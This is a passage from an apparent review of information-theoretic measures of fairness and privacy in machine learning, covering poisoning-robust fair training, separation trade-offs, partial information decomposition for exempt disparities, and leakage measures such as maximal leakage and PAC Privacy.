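For the main test, they flipped 10% of the training labels, all in one group, choosing the flips that would reduce accuracy the most. They used two datasets, with sex as the group attribute in both. COMPAS contains 7,214 criminal records, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years. Adult is the census data that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used, and the task is to predict an income above $50,000. The table gives the "disparate impact" ratio, which is the lower of the two groups' rates of positive predictions divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates. Some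 legal tests use a similar ratio. Adversarial Debiasing is the fairness-only method that FR-Train extends, and Label Bias Correction reweights the training records.

| Data and method | Clean: ratio | Clean: accuracy | Poisoned: ratio | Poisoned: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.465 | 67.4% | 0.454 | 63.1% |
| COMPAS, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.846 | 68.0% | 0.813 | 57.0% |
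| COMPAS, Label Bias Correction | 0.866 | 67.1% | 0.838 | 67.1% |
| COMPAS, FR-Train | 0.838 | 67.6% | 0.846 | 67.0% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.328 | 84.7% | 0.189 | 81.9% |
| Adult, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.850 | 76.7% | 0.755 | 56.3% |
| Adult, Label Bias Correction | 0.825 | 82.5% | 0.760 | 79.2% |
| Adult, FR-Train | 0.828 | 82.4% | 0.847 | 80.9% |

FR-Train loses little from the poisoning, but its advantage on COMPAS is doubtful. When Roh and colleagues repeated the poisoned runs with ten random seeds, it averaged a ratio of 0.827 and an accuracy of 65.3% on COMPAS, both below Label Bias Correction in the table. On Adult, it averaged 0.871 and 79.6%, still better than that method. The mutual information terms also explain only part of FR-Train's performance. On poisoned COMPAS data, accuracy was 58.0% without the robustness discriminator, 62.4% with it, and 67.0% when its output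 was also used to reweight the training records.

Unlike the three other methods in the table, FR-Train needs clean labels. Roh and colleagues paid crowdworkers for them and combined up to 11 answers per record. On COMPAS, the workers' labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression with 66% accuracy, so "clean" here means only free of deliberate tampering. Replacing these with the true labels would have raised FR-Train's accuracy only from 67.0% to 67.4%.

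Roh and colleagues also published the full counts of correct and incorrect predictions on the poisoned Adult data, which are enough to calculate the information quantities. FR-Train predicted a high income for 16.8% of women and 14.2% of men, so $I(\hat Y;Z)$ was only about 0.0008 bits. But it identified 71% of the women who had high incomes and 37% of the men who did. The separation quantity $I(\hat Y;Z|Y)$ was about 0.019 bits, more than twenty times as large. A penalty that targets only independence should be expected to produce this result, since 11% of the women and 32% of the men had high incomes. The paper's supplement also has a version of FR-Train for equalized odds.

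### What separation costs

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) examines how much enforcing separation reduces predictive power. It measures a predictor's violation of separation by $I(\hat Y;Z|Y)$ and its utility by $I(\hat Y;Y)$, the information the prediction carries about the true outcome. The frontier is the highest utility available at each level of violation.

If the designer may use only deterministic predictors, the frontier can have an irregular shape, which randomisation smooths. Suppose one predictor is accurate but unfair and another is fairer but less accurate. If the designer tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between them, and records the result, the combination lies on the straight line between the two. The randomised frontier is therefore concave, so each further reduction in violation loses at least as much utility as the previous reduction of the same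 size. Xu proves that mixing at most two predictors is enough to reach or closely approach any point on this frontier.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss of utility is unavoidable. If the other features carry no information about the group beyond what the outcome carries, and every outcome occurs in every group, then a predictor with perfect separation can do no better than the best predictor that ignores the group attribute. Xu acknowledges that real data rarely meet the first condition exactly. On the Adult dataset, however, a model without sex as an input had almost no violation of separation, and adding sex raised both utility and violation.

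To move along the frontier, Xu penalises an estimate of the violation directly, without a discriminator. Within each batch of training data, the method sorts people by true outcome and then by group, and averages the model's predicted probabilities in each cell. The penalty is

$$\hat I = \sum_y \hat P(y)\sum_z \hat P(z|y)\; D\big(\hat P(\hat Y|y,z)\,\|\,\hat P(\hat Y|y)\big)$$

One measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each group's average prediction with the average for everyone with the same outcome. It is simple and differentiable, but it works only when outcomes and groups fall into a limited number of categories, and the underlying count-based estimate tends to be too high when samples are small.

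Xu tested the penalty on five datasets. On Bank, a set of 45,000 bank marketing records, utility dropped steeply as the violation approached zero, but allowing a very small violation recovered nearly all of the lost utility. On Adult and COMPAS, utility fell gradually as the violation shrank. On CelebA, which has about 203,000 photographs of celebrities, the penalty brought the violation close to zero while keeping utility relatively high. FairDRO, a method that protects the worst-served groups, did slightly better than the penalty on Adult when Xu scored the predicted probabilities, and InfoFair, another information-theoretic method, did slightly better on COMPAS when Xu scored yes-or-no decisions.

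On COMPAS, FR-Train matched or slightly beat Xu's method when the fairness violation was moderate, but its utility collapsed as the violation approached zero. The comparison does not cover poisoned labels, which FR-Train was originally designed to handle.

The fifth dataset, from the American Community Survey, has 20 occupations to predict and nine racial groups. Xu's penalty handled it without modification, while methods for two groups and two outcomes would need many pairwise comparisons. But the main version of the dataset leaves out everybody with missing information and has only 2,576 people for 180 combinations of occupation and race. Xu tested each model on a fifth of these people, fewer than three per combination on average, which is too few to measure a small violation reliably. To check whether leaving people out affected the results, Xu also used a version that includes them, with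 576,000 people.

### Violations that thresholds hide

Xu measured violations both in the model's probabilities and in the yes-or-no decisions based on them, and the two measurements could differ. Suppose that, among applicants who would repay, a model gives every man a 0.9 probability of repaying and every woman 0.6. A lender who approves everyone above 0.5 approves them all, so the decisions show no violation even though the probabilities do. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender would approve all of these men and none of these women.

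The effect was strongest on CelebA, where several competing methods appeared to satisfy separation after thresholding even though their probabilities still depended on the group. Xu had chosen the thresholds to balance accuracy against fairness, so the thresholds corrected part of the problem without changing the model. Anyone who reuses the probabilities, for example to rank applicants or set interest rates, would reintroduce the difference between groups.

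Xu's measure of the probabilities also misses some disparities, because it uses only each group's average. If every man scores 0.6, while half of the women score 0.2 and half score 1.0, both averages are 0.6 and the measured violation is zero. Yet a threshold of 0.5 would approve all of the men and only half of the women. An auditor can cover both cases by measuring how much information the score itself contains about the group, as Steinberg and colleagues do. By the data-processing inequality, decisions made by applying a threshold to the score can't contain more information about the group than the score does.

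### Small groups

Mutual information weights each group by its size. If the approval rates stay at 80% and 40% but women make up 1% of applicants instead of half, the mutual information falls from 0.125 to about 0.005 bits, although each woman's chances don't change. Closing the gap then does little to improve a model's training objective. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes the related risk that, when groups differ in size, a classifier may satisfy a fairness constraint by making more errors on the smaller one.

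*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves that limiting mutual information also limits the gap in approval rates. How strictly it does so depends on each group's share of the population. If the groups are equal in size, the value in this example rules out any gap above about nine percentage points, but if women make up 1% of the population, the same value allows a gap of 40 points.

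Values in bits are also hard to interpret because they have no common upper limit, an objection that *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) raises. Steinberg and colleagues therefore divide by the entropy of the group attribute, so that 1 means the predictions reveal the group completely. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, suggest dividing by the entropy of the decision when comparing different fairness criteria. The two choices behave very differently when one group is small:

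| | Women 50% of applicants | Women 1% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, bits | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Divided by entropy of the group | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| Divided by entropy of the decision | 0.128 | 0.007 |
| Women's divergence from the overall rate, bits | 0.117 | 0.537 |

Dividing by the group's entropy undoes much of the fall, while dividing by the decision's entropy undoes almost none. The last row is more informative. Mutual information is a weighted average of one divergence per group, each comparing that group's decisions with the decisions overall. An auditor who reports these divergences separately will notice that decisions about women differ greatly from decisions overall, however few women there are. But a divergence doesn't show whether women do better or worse, so the auditor should also report the approval rates.

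If a lender approves younger women and older men and refuses everybody else, the decisions may carry no information about sex or age alone, but a full bit about the two together. Monnier and colleagues catch such cases by treating each combination of attributes as its own group. These groups are smaller, and the method needs every one of them in each training batch. That is difficult with datasets like CelebA, where one subgroup can be hundreds of times larger than another.

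### What an auditor can detect

Xu offers a different interpretation of a small value, as a limit on what an auditor can find. Suppose the auditor assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each possible decision, and another to each group, and calculates the covariance between them. Whatever numbers the auditor chooses,

$$|\text{covariance}| \le \sqrt{2\,I(\hat Y;Z)}$$

with the information in nats. A similar bound with $I(\hat Y;Z|Y)$ limits the average covariance among people with the same outcome. In the loan example, 0.125 bits is about 0.086 nats, so the covariance cannot exceed 0.415. An auditor who codes approvals and men as 1, and refusals and women as −1, finds 0.40. With groups of equal size, this number is exactly the gap in approval rates, so the bound is nearly tight.

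The limit on covariance scales with the square root of mutual information, so even 0.01 bits allows a covariance of 0.12, and reducing the limit tenfold requires a hundredfold reduction in mutual information. The covariance also shrinks when one group is small. If women are 1% of applicants, the gap of 40 percentage points produces a covariance of only 0.016.

The bound applies to the true mutual information, which an auditor has to infer from a sample. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, study a data owner who converts each record into a code and releases only the codes. Their counterexample has infinitely many codes, and a coin toss for each code assigns everybody with that code to the same group. The first code covers half of all people, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. The codes reveal everybody's group, yet the mutual information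 between a record and its code is finite. Gitiaux and Rangwala conclude that no auditor with a finite sample would detect any disparity. This conclusion is too strong, because an auditor with 100 records would on average have seen the codes of about 91% of people.

Suppose each person's record is encoded as one of a million equally common codes. An auditor with 1,000 records has seen the codes of at most 0.1% of people and can only guess how the other codes relate to group. Each code carries only about 20 bits of information about the record, so a modest limit on that information does not ensure that an audit will succeed. The mutual information between code and group is still close to one bit, so the fairness measure is correct, but the auditor cannot estimate it from this sample.

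Gitiaux and Rangwala propose limiting a different quantity, the chi-squared mutual information between record and code, which is almost a million in this variant. Adding Gaussian noise to the codes keeps it finite. In a test on artificial data with no noise added to the codes, the disparity was 0.05 out of a maximum of 1 when measured with the discriminator from training, but 0.79 with a new classifier. With noise, the disparities were 0.08 and 0.13, but the error in reconstructing the original data rose from 0.09 to 1.19.

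### Fairness overfitting

A model can also be fair on its training data and unfair on new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found this on the COMPAS dataset with ordinary training and with three fairness methods, especially with little data. Some of the fairness methods widened the gap in fairness between training and new data, sometimes doubling it.

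Laakom and colleagues derive upper limits on the expected discrepancy. For independence with two groups, one of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}\right)^2\right] I(W;V)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records, $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of records in each group, $W$ is the trained model's weights, and $V$ is the features and groups in the training data. The mutual information in this formula measures how much the model depends on its particular training sample. The limit is lower when the model depends less on that sample and when the groups are closer in size.

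The second factor suggested a simple remedy, drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS training records and sex as the group attribute, this lowered the gap on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 for the DiffDP method. With 250 records, the gap fell only from 0.056 to 0.042. For Prejudice Remover, an older method that penalises mutual information, balancing lowered the gap only from 0.136 to 0.126 with 2,500 records.

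Balancing training batches does not make up for a lack of data about a small group. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a sample size sufficient for groups with equal rates in training to also have equal rates in the population, within a chosen margin. This size grows with $(1/p_0+1/p_1)^2$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the population. If one group makes up 1% of applicants, the sufficient sample is about 640 times as large as for two groups of equal size, other things being equal.

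## Separating justified from unjustified differences between groups

A fire service may test whether applicants can lift heavy weights, even if more men than women pass. Its hiring decisions will then carry information about sex, and a developer who penalises that information when training a hiring model will push the model to rely less on the test. Under US law, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that the business needs it, and the Equal Pay Act allows pay differences between men and women based on seniority or merit. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, however, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose aptitude tests were not related to the job.

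Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, try to build this defence into a measure. They call a feature critical if the job requires it. They split the disparity in a model's decisions into an exempt part, which the critical features explain, and a non-exempt remainder. The mutual information between decisions and group can overstate the problem because it includes both parts, and it can also miss a disparity altogether.

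### Zero information, but sex affects every decision

Suppose a lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant. If it lands heads, the lender approves men and refuses women, and tails reverses this. The decision is the exclusive-or of sex and the coin, so it depends only on whether the two match. Half of the men and half of the women get a loan, so the decision carries zero bits of information about sex. Yet with the same toss, every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different.

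With a real coin this may be harmless, and Dutta and colleagues point out that such randomisation could even protect against discrimination. But it is harmful if skill replaces the coin. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are skilled programmers, and a company shows a job ad only to skilled men and unskilled women. The probabilities are the same as before, so the mutual information is still zero, but no skilled woman sees the ad.

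An auditor who knows each person's skill can detect the pattern, because skill and the decision together reveal sex. The conditional mutual information between sex and the decision, given skill, is one bit. But conditioning can also cause false alarms, because it mixes two kinds of information.

### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010. It splits the information that two variables $A$ and $B$ jointly carry about a third variable $Z$ into four parts:

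$$I(Z;(A,B)) = \text{Red}(Z{:}A,B) + \text{Syn}(Z{:}A,B) + \text{Uni}(Z{:}A|B) + \text{Uni}(Z{:}B|A)$$

Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, give an example of each kind:

- Unique information is in one variable but not the other. Shopping preferences may reveal something about gender that an address doesn't.
- Redundant information is in both. A postcode and a county may reveal the same thing about race.
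- Synergistic information appears only when someone has both variables. Single digits of a postcode may reveal nothing about race, while the whole postcode reveals a lot.

The parts also add up to the ordinary quantities:

$$I(Z;A) = \text{Uni}(Z{:}A|B) + \text{Red}(Z{:}A,B)$$

$$I(Z;A|B) = \text{Uni}(Z{:}A|B) + \text{Syn}(Z{:}A,B)$$

Conditioning on $B$ therefore removes the redundant information and adds the synergistic information.

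These equations don't determine the four parts, but a definition of any one part fixes the others. Dutta and colleagues use a definition of unique information that Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014:

$$\text{Uni}(Z{:}A|B) = \min_{Q\in\Delta} I_Q(Z;A|B)$$

The set $\Delta$ contains every joint distribution that keeps the true relationships between $Z$ and $A$ and between $Z$ and $B$. The relationship between $A$ and $B$ may change, and the minimum occurs at a distribution without synergy. In the ad example, sex is independent of the decision and of skill, so $\Delta$ includes a distribution in which all three are independent. The conditional mutual information is zero under that distribution. The unique and redundant information are therefore both zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

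The unique information in $A$ is zero exactly when adding random noise to $B$ can produce a variable that is related to $Z$ just as $A$ is. In that case, $A$ is never more useful than $B$ for a decision that depends on $Z$.

### Six requirements for a measure

Dutta and colleagues start from a causal model of how sex and other factors produce each feature. They define total disparity as $I(Z;(\hat Y,U))$, where $U$ stands for the factors that sex doesn't cause, such as inborn ability. Total disparity is zero exactly when changing a person's sex, with $U$ held fixed, never changes the decision. This condition is called counterfactual fairness. In the exclusive-or example, total disparity is one bit.

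They then require six things of any measure of non-exempt disparity:

- It is zero if sex has no causal influence on the decision.
- It is positive if the decision contains unique information about sex that the critical features lack.
- It is positive for hidden disparity such as the job ad, but zero if the critical features fully account for the influence of sex.
- It equals total disparity if no feature is critical.
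- It never rises when another feature becomes critical.
- It is zero if every feature is critical.

Their own measure meets all six:

$$M = \min_{U_a,\,U_b}\ \text{Uni}\big((Z,U_a){:}(\hat Y,U_b)\,\big|\,X_c\big)$$

Here $X_c$ is the set of critical features, and the minimum is over all ways of dividing the factors in $U$ into two groups, $U_a$ and $U_b$. Suppose a hiring score is the sum of a coding test, which is critical, and an aptitude test, which is not, and that men have an advantage on the coding test. With coding ability in $U_a$ and aptitude in $U_b$, sex and coding ability give no further information about the score or aptitude once the coding result is known, so $M$ is zero. If men have the advantage on the aptitude test instead, every division gives at least one bit.

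Dutta and colleagues arrived at the requirements through six thought experiments. The table gives the quantities in bits, assuming that sex and each ability are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The critical feature is the coding result or coding skill, except where noted in the table.

| Case | $I(\hat Y;Z)$ | Unique information | $I(\hat Y;Z\mid X_c)$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both tests, head start for men in coding | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
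| Sum of both tests, head start for men in aptitude | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Head start for men in coding, but hiring by true ability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ad for skilled men and unskilled women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same ad, no critical feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coding result minus true ability | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first two cases, the mutual information is the same, although only the second disparity needs a justification. In the third case, conditioning raises a false alarm. If a man and a woman both have the middle coding result, the woman has more ability, because the man had a head start. A company that hires by ability therefore treats them differently, and conditional mutual information registers this as disparity.

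In the last case, sex influences the score only through the coding test, so a measure that follows causal paths would exempt all of that influence. But subtracting ability from the coding result leaves only sex. Dutta and colleagues argue that the coding test alone can't justify this score, because the company needed the other feature to isolate sex.

### Why data on decisions are not enough

An observational measure uses only the joint distribution of group, features and decisions. Dutta and colleagues prove that no such measure can meet all six requirements. Their proof uses an example of two companies whose data look identical.

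Suppose two companies hire using a coding test. At the first, the test reports skill correctly for one sex and reverses the result for the other. The company knows each applicant's sex, so it undoes the reversal and hires by true skill. At the second, the test is correct for everybody, but the company reverses the result for one sex before hiring. A measure of unjustified difference must be zero at the first company, because sex has no influence on who gets hired there, and positive at the second. But the two datasets have the same distribution, with sex and test result independent and the decision equal to their exclusive-or. More data therefore wouldn't help an auditor distinguish the two cases, and the auditor would have to find out how the test works.

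Since auditors rarely have a full causal model, Dutta and colleagues offer three observational substitutes. Unique information, $\text{Uni}(Z{:}\hat Y|X_c)$, meets four of the requirements. It gives no false positives for non-exempt disparity, but it misses hidden disparity. Conditional mutual information, $I(Z;\hat Y|X_c)$, meets only two, but it detects the hidden disparity in the ad example when skill is critical. The third substitute also conditions on other features that the analyst picks. It meets only the requirement that complete exemption gives zero, but with the right features it can detect the disparity in the ad example even when skill is not critical.

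To compare the substitutes, Dutta and colleagues trained neural networks to decide who would see job ads in four simulated scenarios. Because they knew the causal models, they could calculate $M$ exactly. In the scenario for a reporter's job, writing samples were the critical feature and being a native English speaker was the group attribute. Penalising any of the three substitutes gave a better trade-off between accuracy and non-exempt disparity than penalising violations of independence or separation.

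For an editor's job, the training labels favoured good writers whose politics suited the newspaper, but also included poor writers whose politics did not, to make the selection look neutral. Only the two conditional measures detected this. When writing ability was no longer treated as critical, only the measure with an extra feature worked, and the researchers had chosen that feature knowing what caused the problem. In the last scenario, the labels were fair, but both conditional measures raised false alarms. Penalising these measures reduced accuracy significantly and slightly increased the true non-exempt disparity.

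The penalty approximated the unique information. It was the information about the group in the decision minus the information about the group in the critical feature, with negative values set to zero. The two are equal for jointly Gaussian variables, but in general the unique information can be higher, so a penalty of zero doesn't prove that the decision is justified.

Dutta and colleagues also trained models on the Adult census data, with working hours as the critical feature and sex as the group attribute. Penalising mutual information lowered it, but left conditional mutual information higher than mutual information. Some of the remaining conditional mutual information was synergy, which could be hidden discrimination or a false alarm. Nobody knows the causal model behind the census data, so the experiment can't show which it was.

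### Group, prediction and outcome

Hamman and Dutta use the same decomposition to compare independence, separation and sufficiency, with the true outcome $Y$ in place of the critical features:

$$I(\hat Y;Z) = \text{Uni}(Z{:}\hat Y|Y) + \text{Red}(Z{:}\hat Y,Y)$$

$$I(\hat Y;Z|Y) = \text{Uni}(Z{:}\hat Y|Y) + \text{Syn}(Z{:}\hat Y,Y)$$

$$I(Y;Z|\hat Y) = \text{Uni}(Z{:}Y|\hat Y) + \text{Syn}(Z{:}\hat Y,Y)$$

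They prove that if prediction and outcome together carry any information about the group, at least one of the three quantities is above zero. If the outcome alone carries such information, the model must violate independence or sufficiency.

Both results also follow from the chain rule for mutual information, without any decomposition:

$$I(\hat Y;Z) + I(Y;Z|\hat Y) = I(Y;Z) + I(\hat Y;Z|Y)$$

The developer can't change $I(Y;Z)$, which depends only on the population. In the earlier example with ten loan applicants, it is 0.125 bits. For the lender who approves three men and three women, independence is zero and separation is 0.115, so sufficiency must be 0.239, allowing for rounding.

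The decomposition also shows where violations of separation and sufficiency overlap. For the lender with equal approval rates, the 0.115 bits are all synergy, which counts towards both violations, so removing it would improve both separation and sufficiency.

On the Adult data, Hamman and Dutta measured $I(Y;Z)$ at 0.037 bits. When they penalised violations of all three criteria, the independence and separation quantities fell to zero, to three decimal places, and the sufficiency quantity was 0.037 bits. A model that gives everybody the same answer would produce the same numbers, so they are not enough to show a trade-off between fairness criteria. When the outcome is binary and its rate differs between groups, a model that satisfies independence and separation exactly can't carry any information about the outcome. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, which would have shown how much predictive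 power was left.

### Competing definitions

Researchers do not agree on how to split information into parts. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches. The choice of approach can change whether a disparity is exempt. Suppose the group attribute combines sex and age band, which are independent and each have two equally common values. A decision reveals only sex, and the critical feature reveals only age band. Under Williams and Beer's original definition, the decision and the critical feature share one bit of redundant information about the group attribute, so the whole disparity is exempt. Under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, they share no redundant information, so none of the disparity is exempt.

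The second answer is clearly better here, and Liardi and colleagues find that this definition has more of the properties researchers want than any other. But critics say it can overestimate redundancy. In Dutta and colleagues' scheme, redundancy with the critical features counts as exempt, so an overestimate would make decisions look more justified than they are. The definition also handles only two sources at a time, so it can compare a decision with all the critical features taken together but can't divide the exempt disparity among them.

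*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no decomposition can obey a chain rule while also having parts that are never negative and ignoring how the values are labelled. Under a chain rule, the exempt disparity for sex and race together would equal the exempt disparity for sex plus the exempt disparity for race within each sex. Without one, an auditor examining both can't assume that the two amounts add up to the combined exempt disparity.

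Recent applications use different definitions. *Auditing Algorithmic Bias in Transformer-Based Trading* (2025) uses Kolchinsky's definition to examine trading models, while *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the one by Bertschinger and colleagues. The proof about the two companies and the chain-rule argument about the three fairness criteria hold under any definition.

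### Who decides what is exempt

Some auditors avoid a full causal model by listing features that could stand in for the group attribute. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the audit compares each applicant's score before and after neutralising these proxies, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Each flag provides a concrete example of the proxies' influence, but the audit misses any proxy that isn't on the list.

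The list is hard to draw up because surnames, occupations and postcodes can carry information about race or sex. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), practitioners often grade features as low, medium or high risk, but it is unclear which thresholds would suit different demographic groups.

Somebody must also choose the critical features. Dutta and colleagues assume that the list is given, and recommend that engineers draw it up with lawyers and social scientists. The same choice arises in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which proposes that explanations of a model's decisions should not depend on group membership among people with the same task-relevant features. An employer who writes the list has an incentive to make it long, because adding a feature can never raise the measured disparity (the fifth requirement) and declaring every feature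 critical brings it to zero (the sixth).

Even a sensible list of critical features can exempt too much of the gap between groups. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey et al., 2022) describes a model that predicts who will pass a hiring test from each applicant's degree. Among men, 80% have a degree in maths and 20% in statistics, while among women the proportions are reversed. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. But a model that must predict pass or fail with as few errors as possible predicts that all maths graduates will pass and all statistics graduates will fail, which widens the gap to 60 points. If the employer declares the degree critical, the whole gap is exempt, because the model uses nothing else.

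US courts can go further than this calculation. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes a three-step process in which a plaintiff shows a disparity, the company argues business necessity, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory system that also meets the company's needs. A measure of exempt disparity helps only with the second step. In the degree example, the model is right 51% of the time, while a coin toss would be right 50% of the time and produce no gap between men and women.

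## Privacy as a limit on what an attacker can infer

Fairness measures concern a group attribute that an auditor usually knows, whereas privacy measures concern a secret, such as a password or a diagnosis, that an attacker tries to infer from whatever a system releases. A release that has less mutual information with the secret is not always safer, as a counterexample by the computer scientist Smith shows. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) uses this counterexample to argue for a different measure.

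### Less information, but an easier guess

Suppose the secret is a 64-bit key and all $2^{64}$ keys are equally likely. Compare two ways in which a system might leak it:

- The all-or-nothing leak reveals the whole key if its last three bits are zero, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it reveals only that they are not all zero.
- The nine-bit leak always reveals the first nine bits and nothing else.

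In both cases the key determines the output, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the output. The nine-bit leak has 512 equally likely outputs, which makes 9 bits. The all-or-nothing leak produces the same uninformative message with probability 7/8, and each of the keys it can reveal with probability $2^{-64}$:

$$I = \tfrac78\log_2\tfrac87 + \tfrac18\times 64 \approx 0.17 + 8 = 8.17 \text{ bits}$$

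An attacker who gets one guess at the key succeeds about one time in eight after the all-or-nothing leak, but only about once in 36 quadrillion after the nine-bit leak, which leaves 55 bits unknown. The all-or-nothing leak is far more dangerous, yet it has less mutual information, because mutual information counts a 64-bit disclosure that happens one time in eight as 8 bits, the same as a disclosure of 8 bits every time.

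### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues measure the attacker's chance of guessing correctly instead. Let $X$ be the secret data, $Y$ the output, and $U$ anything the attacker might want to know that depends on $X$. Maximal leakage is

$$\mathcal{L}(X\to Y) = \max_U\ \log_2\frac{P(\text{correct guess of } U \text{ after seeing } Y)}{P(\text{correct guess of } U \text{ without } Y)}$$

A leakage of $\ell$ bits means seeing the output multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most $2^\ell$, whatever the attacker is trying to guess. The designer often doesn't know what that is. For example, someone who observes the timing of network packets in a remote login session may be trying to work out the password from the rhythm of the typing.

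Searching through every possible $U$ would take forever, but Issa and colleagues prove that for finite sets of values the answer is simple:

$$\mathcal{L}(X\to Y) = \log_2\sum_y \max_x P(y|x)$$

The all-or-nothing leak has $2^{61}+1$ possible outputs, and each is certain to occur for some key, so its maximal leakage is just over 61 bits. Multiplying the original $2^{-64}$ chance of guessing the key by $2^{61}$ gives the one-in-eight chance after the leak. The nine-bit leak still has a maximal leakage of 9 bits. In the loan example, the highest probability of approval is 0.8, for men, and the highest probability of refusal is 0.6, for women. These add up to 1.4, and seeing the decision raises the chance of guessing the applicant's sex by that factor, from 50% to 70%.

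The result stays the same if the attacker chooses what to guess after seeing the output, makes several guesses, or accepts an approximate guess. The formula depends only on which secrets are possible, not on how likely they are. This helps a designer who doesn't know what the attacker expects, but it makes leakage hard to estimate from data. A secret too rare to appear in the sample can change the leakage, so no sample size guarantees a good estimate unless the analyst knows how rare the rarest secret is.

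Mutual information never exceeds maximal leakage, but it can be smaller by any factor. If a survey respondent gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question 51% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits and the maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, a hundred times as much.

### Average and worst outputs

Maximal leakage still averages over outputs, so it tolerates an output that gives everything away as long as it is rare. Issa and colleagues consider this acceptable for side channels such as packet timings, but not for an individual's medical data or a public database. For those cases they define maximal realizable leakage, which uses the most revealing output instead of the average:

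$$\max_{x,y}\ \log_2\frac{P(y|x)}{P(y)}$$

Local differential privacy is stricter still. It is a form of differential privacy in which people add noise to their own data before anybody collects them, and it compares the probabilities of an output under any two secrets:

$$\max_{y,x,x'}\ \log_2\frac{P(y|x)}{P(y|x')}$$

Issa and colleagues prove that this equals the maximal realizable leakage under the least favourable assumption about how likely each secret is. The table gives all four measures, in bits, for Smith's two leaks, the loan decision, and a release that discloses a yes-or-no fact about one person chosen at random from a thousand.

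| | All-or-nothing leak | Nine-bit leak | Loan decision | Fact about one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Maximal leakage | 61 | 9 | 0.485 | 0.0014 |
| Maximal realizable leakage | 64 | 9 | 0.585 | 1 |
| Local differential privacy | unlimited | unlimited | 1.585 | unlimited |

Maximal leakage ranks Smith's two leaks sensibly but hardly reflects the disclosure in the last column, which maximal realizable leakage does capture. Both of Smith's leaks fail local differential privacy outright, because each has outputs that are impossible under some keys, so this criterion doesn't distinguish the dangerous leak from the mild one.

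Gilani, Kurri and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Privacy Measures via Maximal (α, β)-Leakage (MαbeL)*, place several privacy measures, including maximal leakage and local differential privacy, in one family. Adjusting one parameter gradually shifts the focus from the average output, which gives maximal leakage, to the worst output, which gives local differential privacy. They don't recommend a setting, and accept that no single measure suits every use.

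### PAC Privacy

Ordinary differential privacy protects individual records in a dataset that somebody else holds. It requires that, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one record, and any set $W$ of outputs,

$$P(M(x)\in W) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(x')\in W) + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the procedure that turns data into outputs, and smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. To choose the noise, the designer has to know how much one record could change the output in the worst case. Computing this is intractable in general, and nobody has a tight bound for training a neural network.

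*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) avoids the worst case by defining privacy in terms of what an attacker can't do. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. A user draws data $X$ from a distribution and publishes $M(X)$, the output of a procedure $M$. The attacker knows the distribution and the procedure, has unlimited computing power, and returns an estimate of $X$. A criterion fixed in advance defines success, such as coming within a certain distance of the true data or correctly stating whether a particular person's record was included. The procedure is private at level $\delta$ if no attacker can succeed with probability $1-\delta$ or more.

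Mutual information enters through a theorem. Let $p_0$ be the attacker's best chance of success before the release and $p$ the chance afterwards. Then

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \le I(X;M(X))$$

with the information in nats. The proof compares the real attack with an imaginary one in which the attacker receives an output computed from unrelated data. The imaginary attack can't succeed more often than $p_0$. The divergence between the two situations is the mutual information, and checking whether the attacker succeeded is a form of data processing, which can't increase the divergence.

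For a 50-50 question, a success rate of 60% gives $0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.02$. A budget of 0.02 nats therefore lets an attacker's success rate rise from 50% to at most about 60%. A designer can also calculate the budget from the highest acceptable success rate, as *Private Linear Regression with Differential Privacy and PAC Privacy* (2024) does. The table shows the limits for a 50-50 question and for one that the attacker would otherwise get right 1% of the time.

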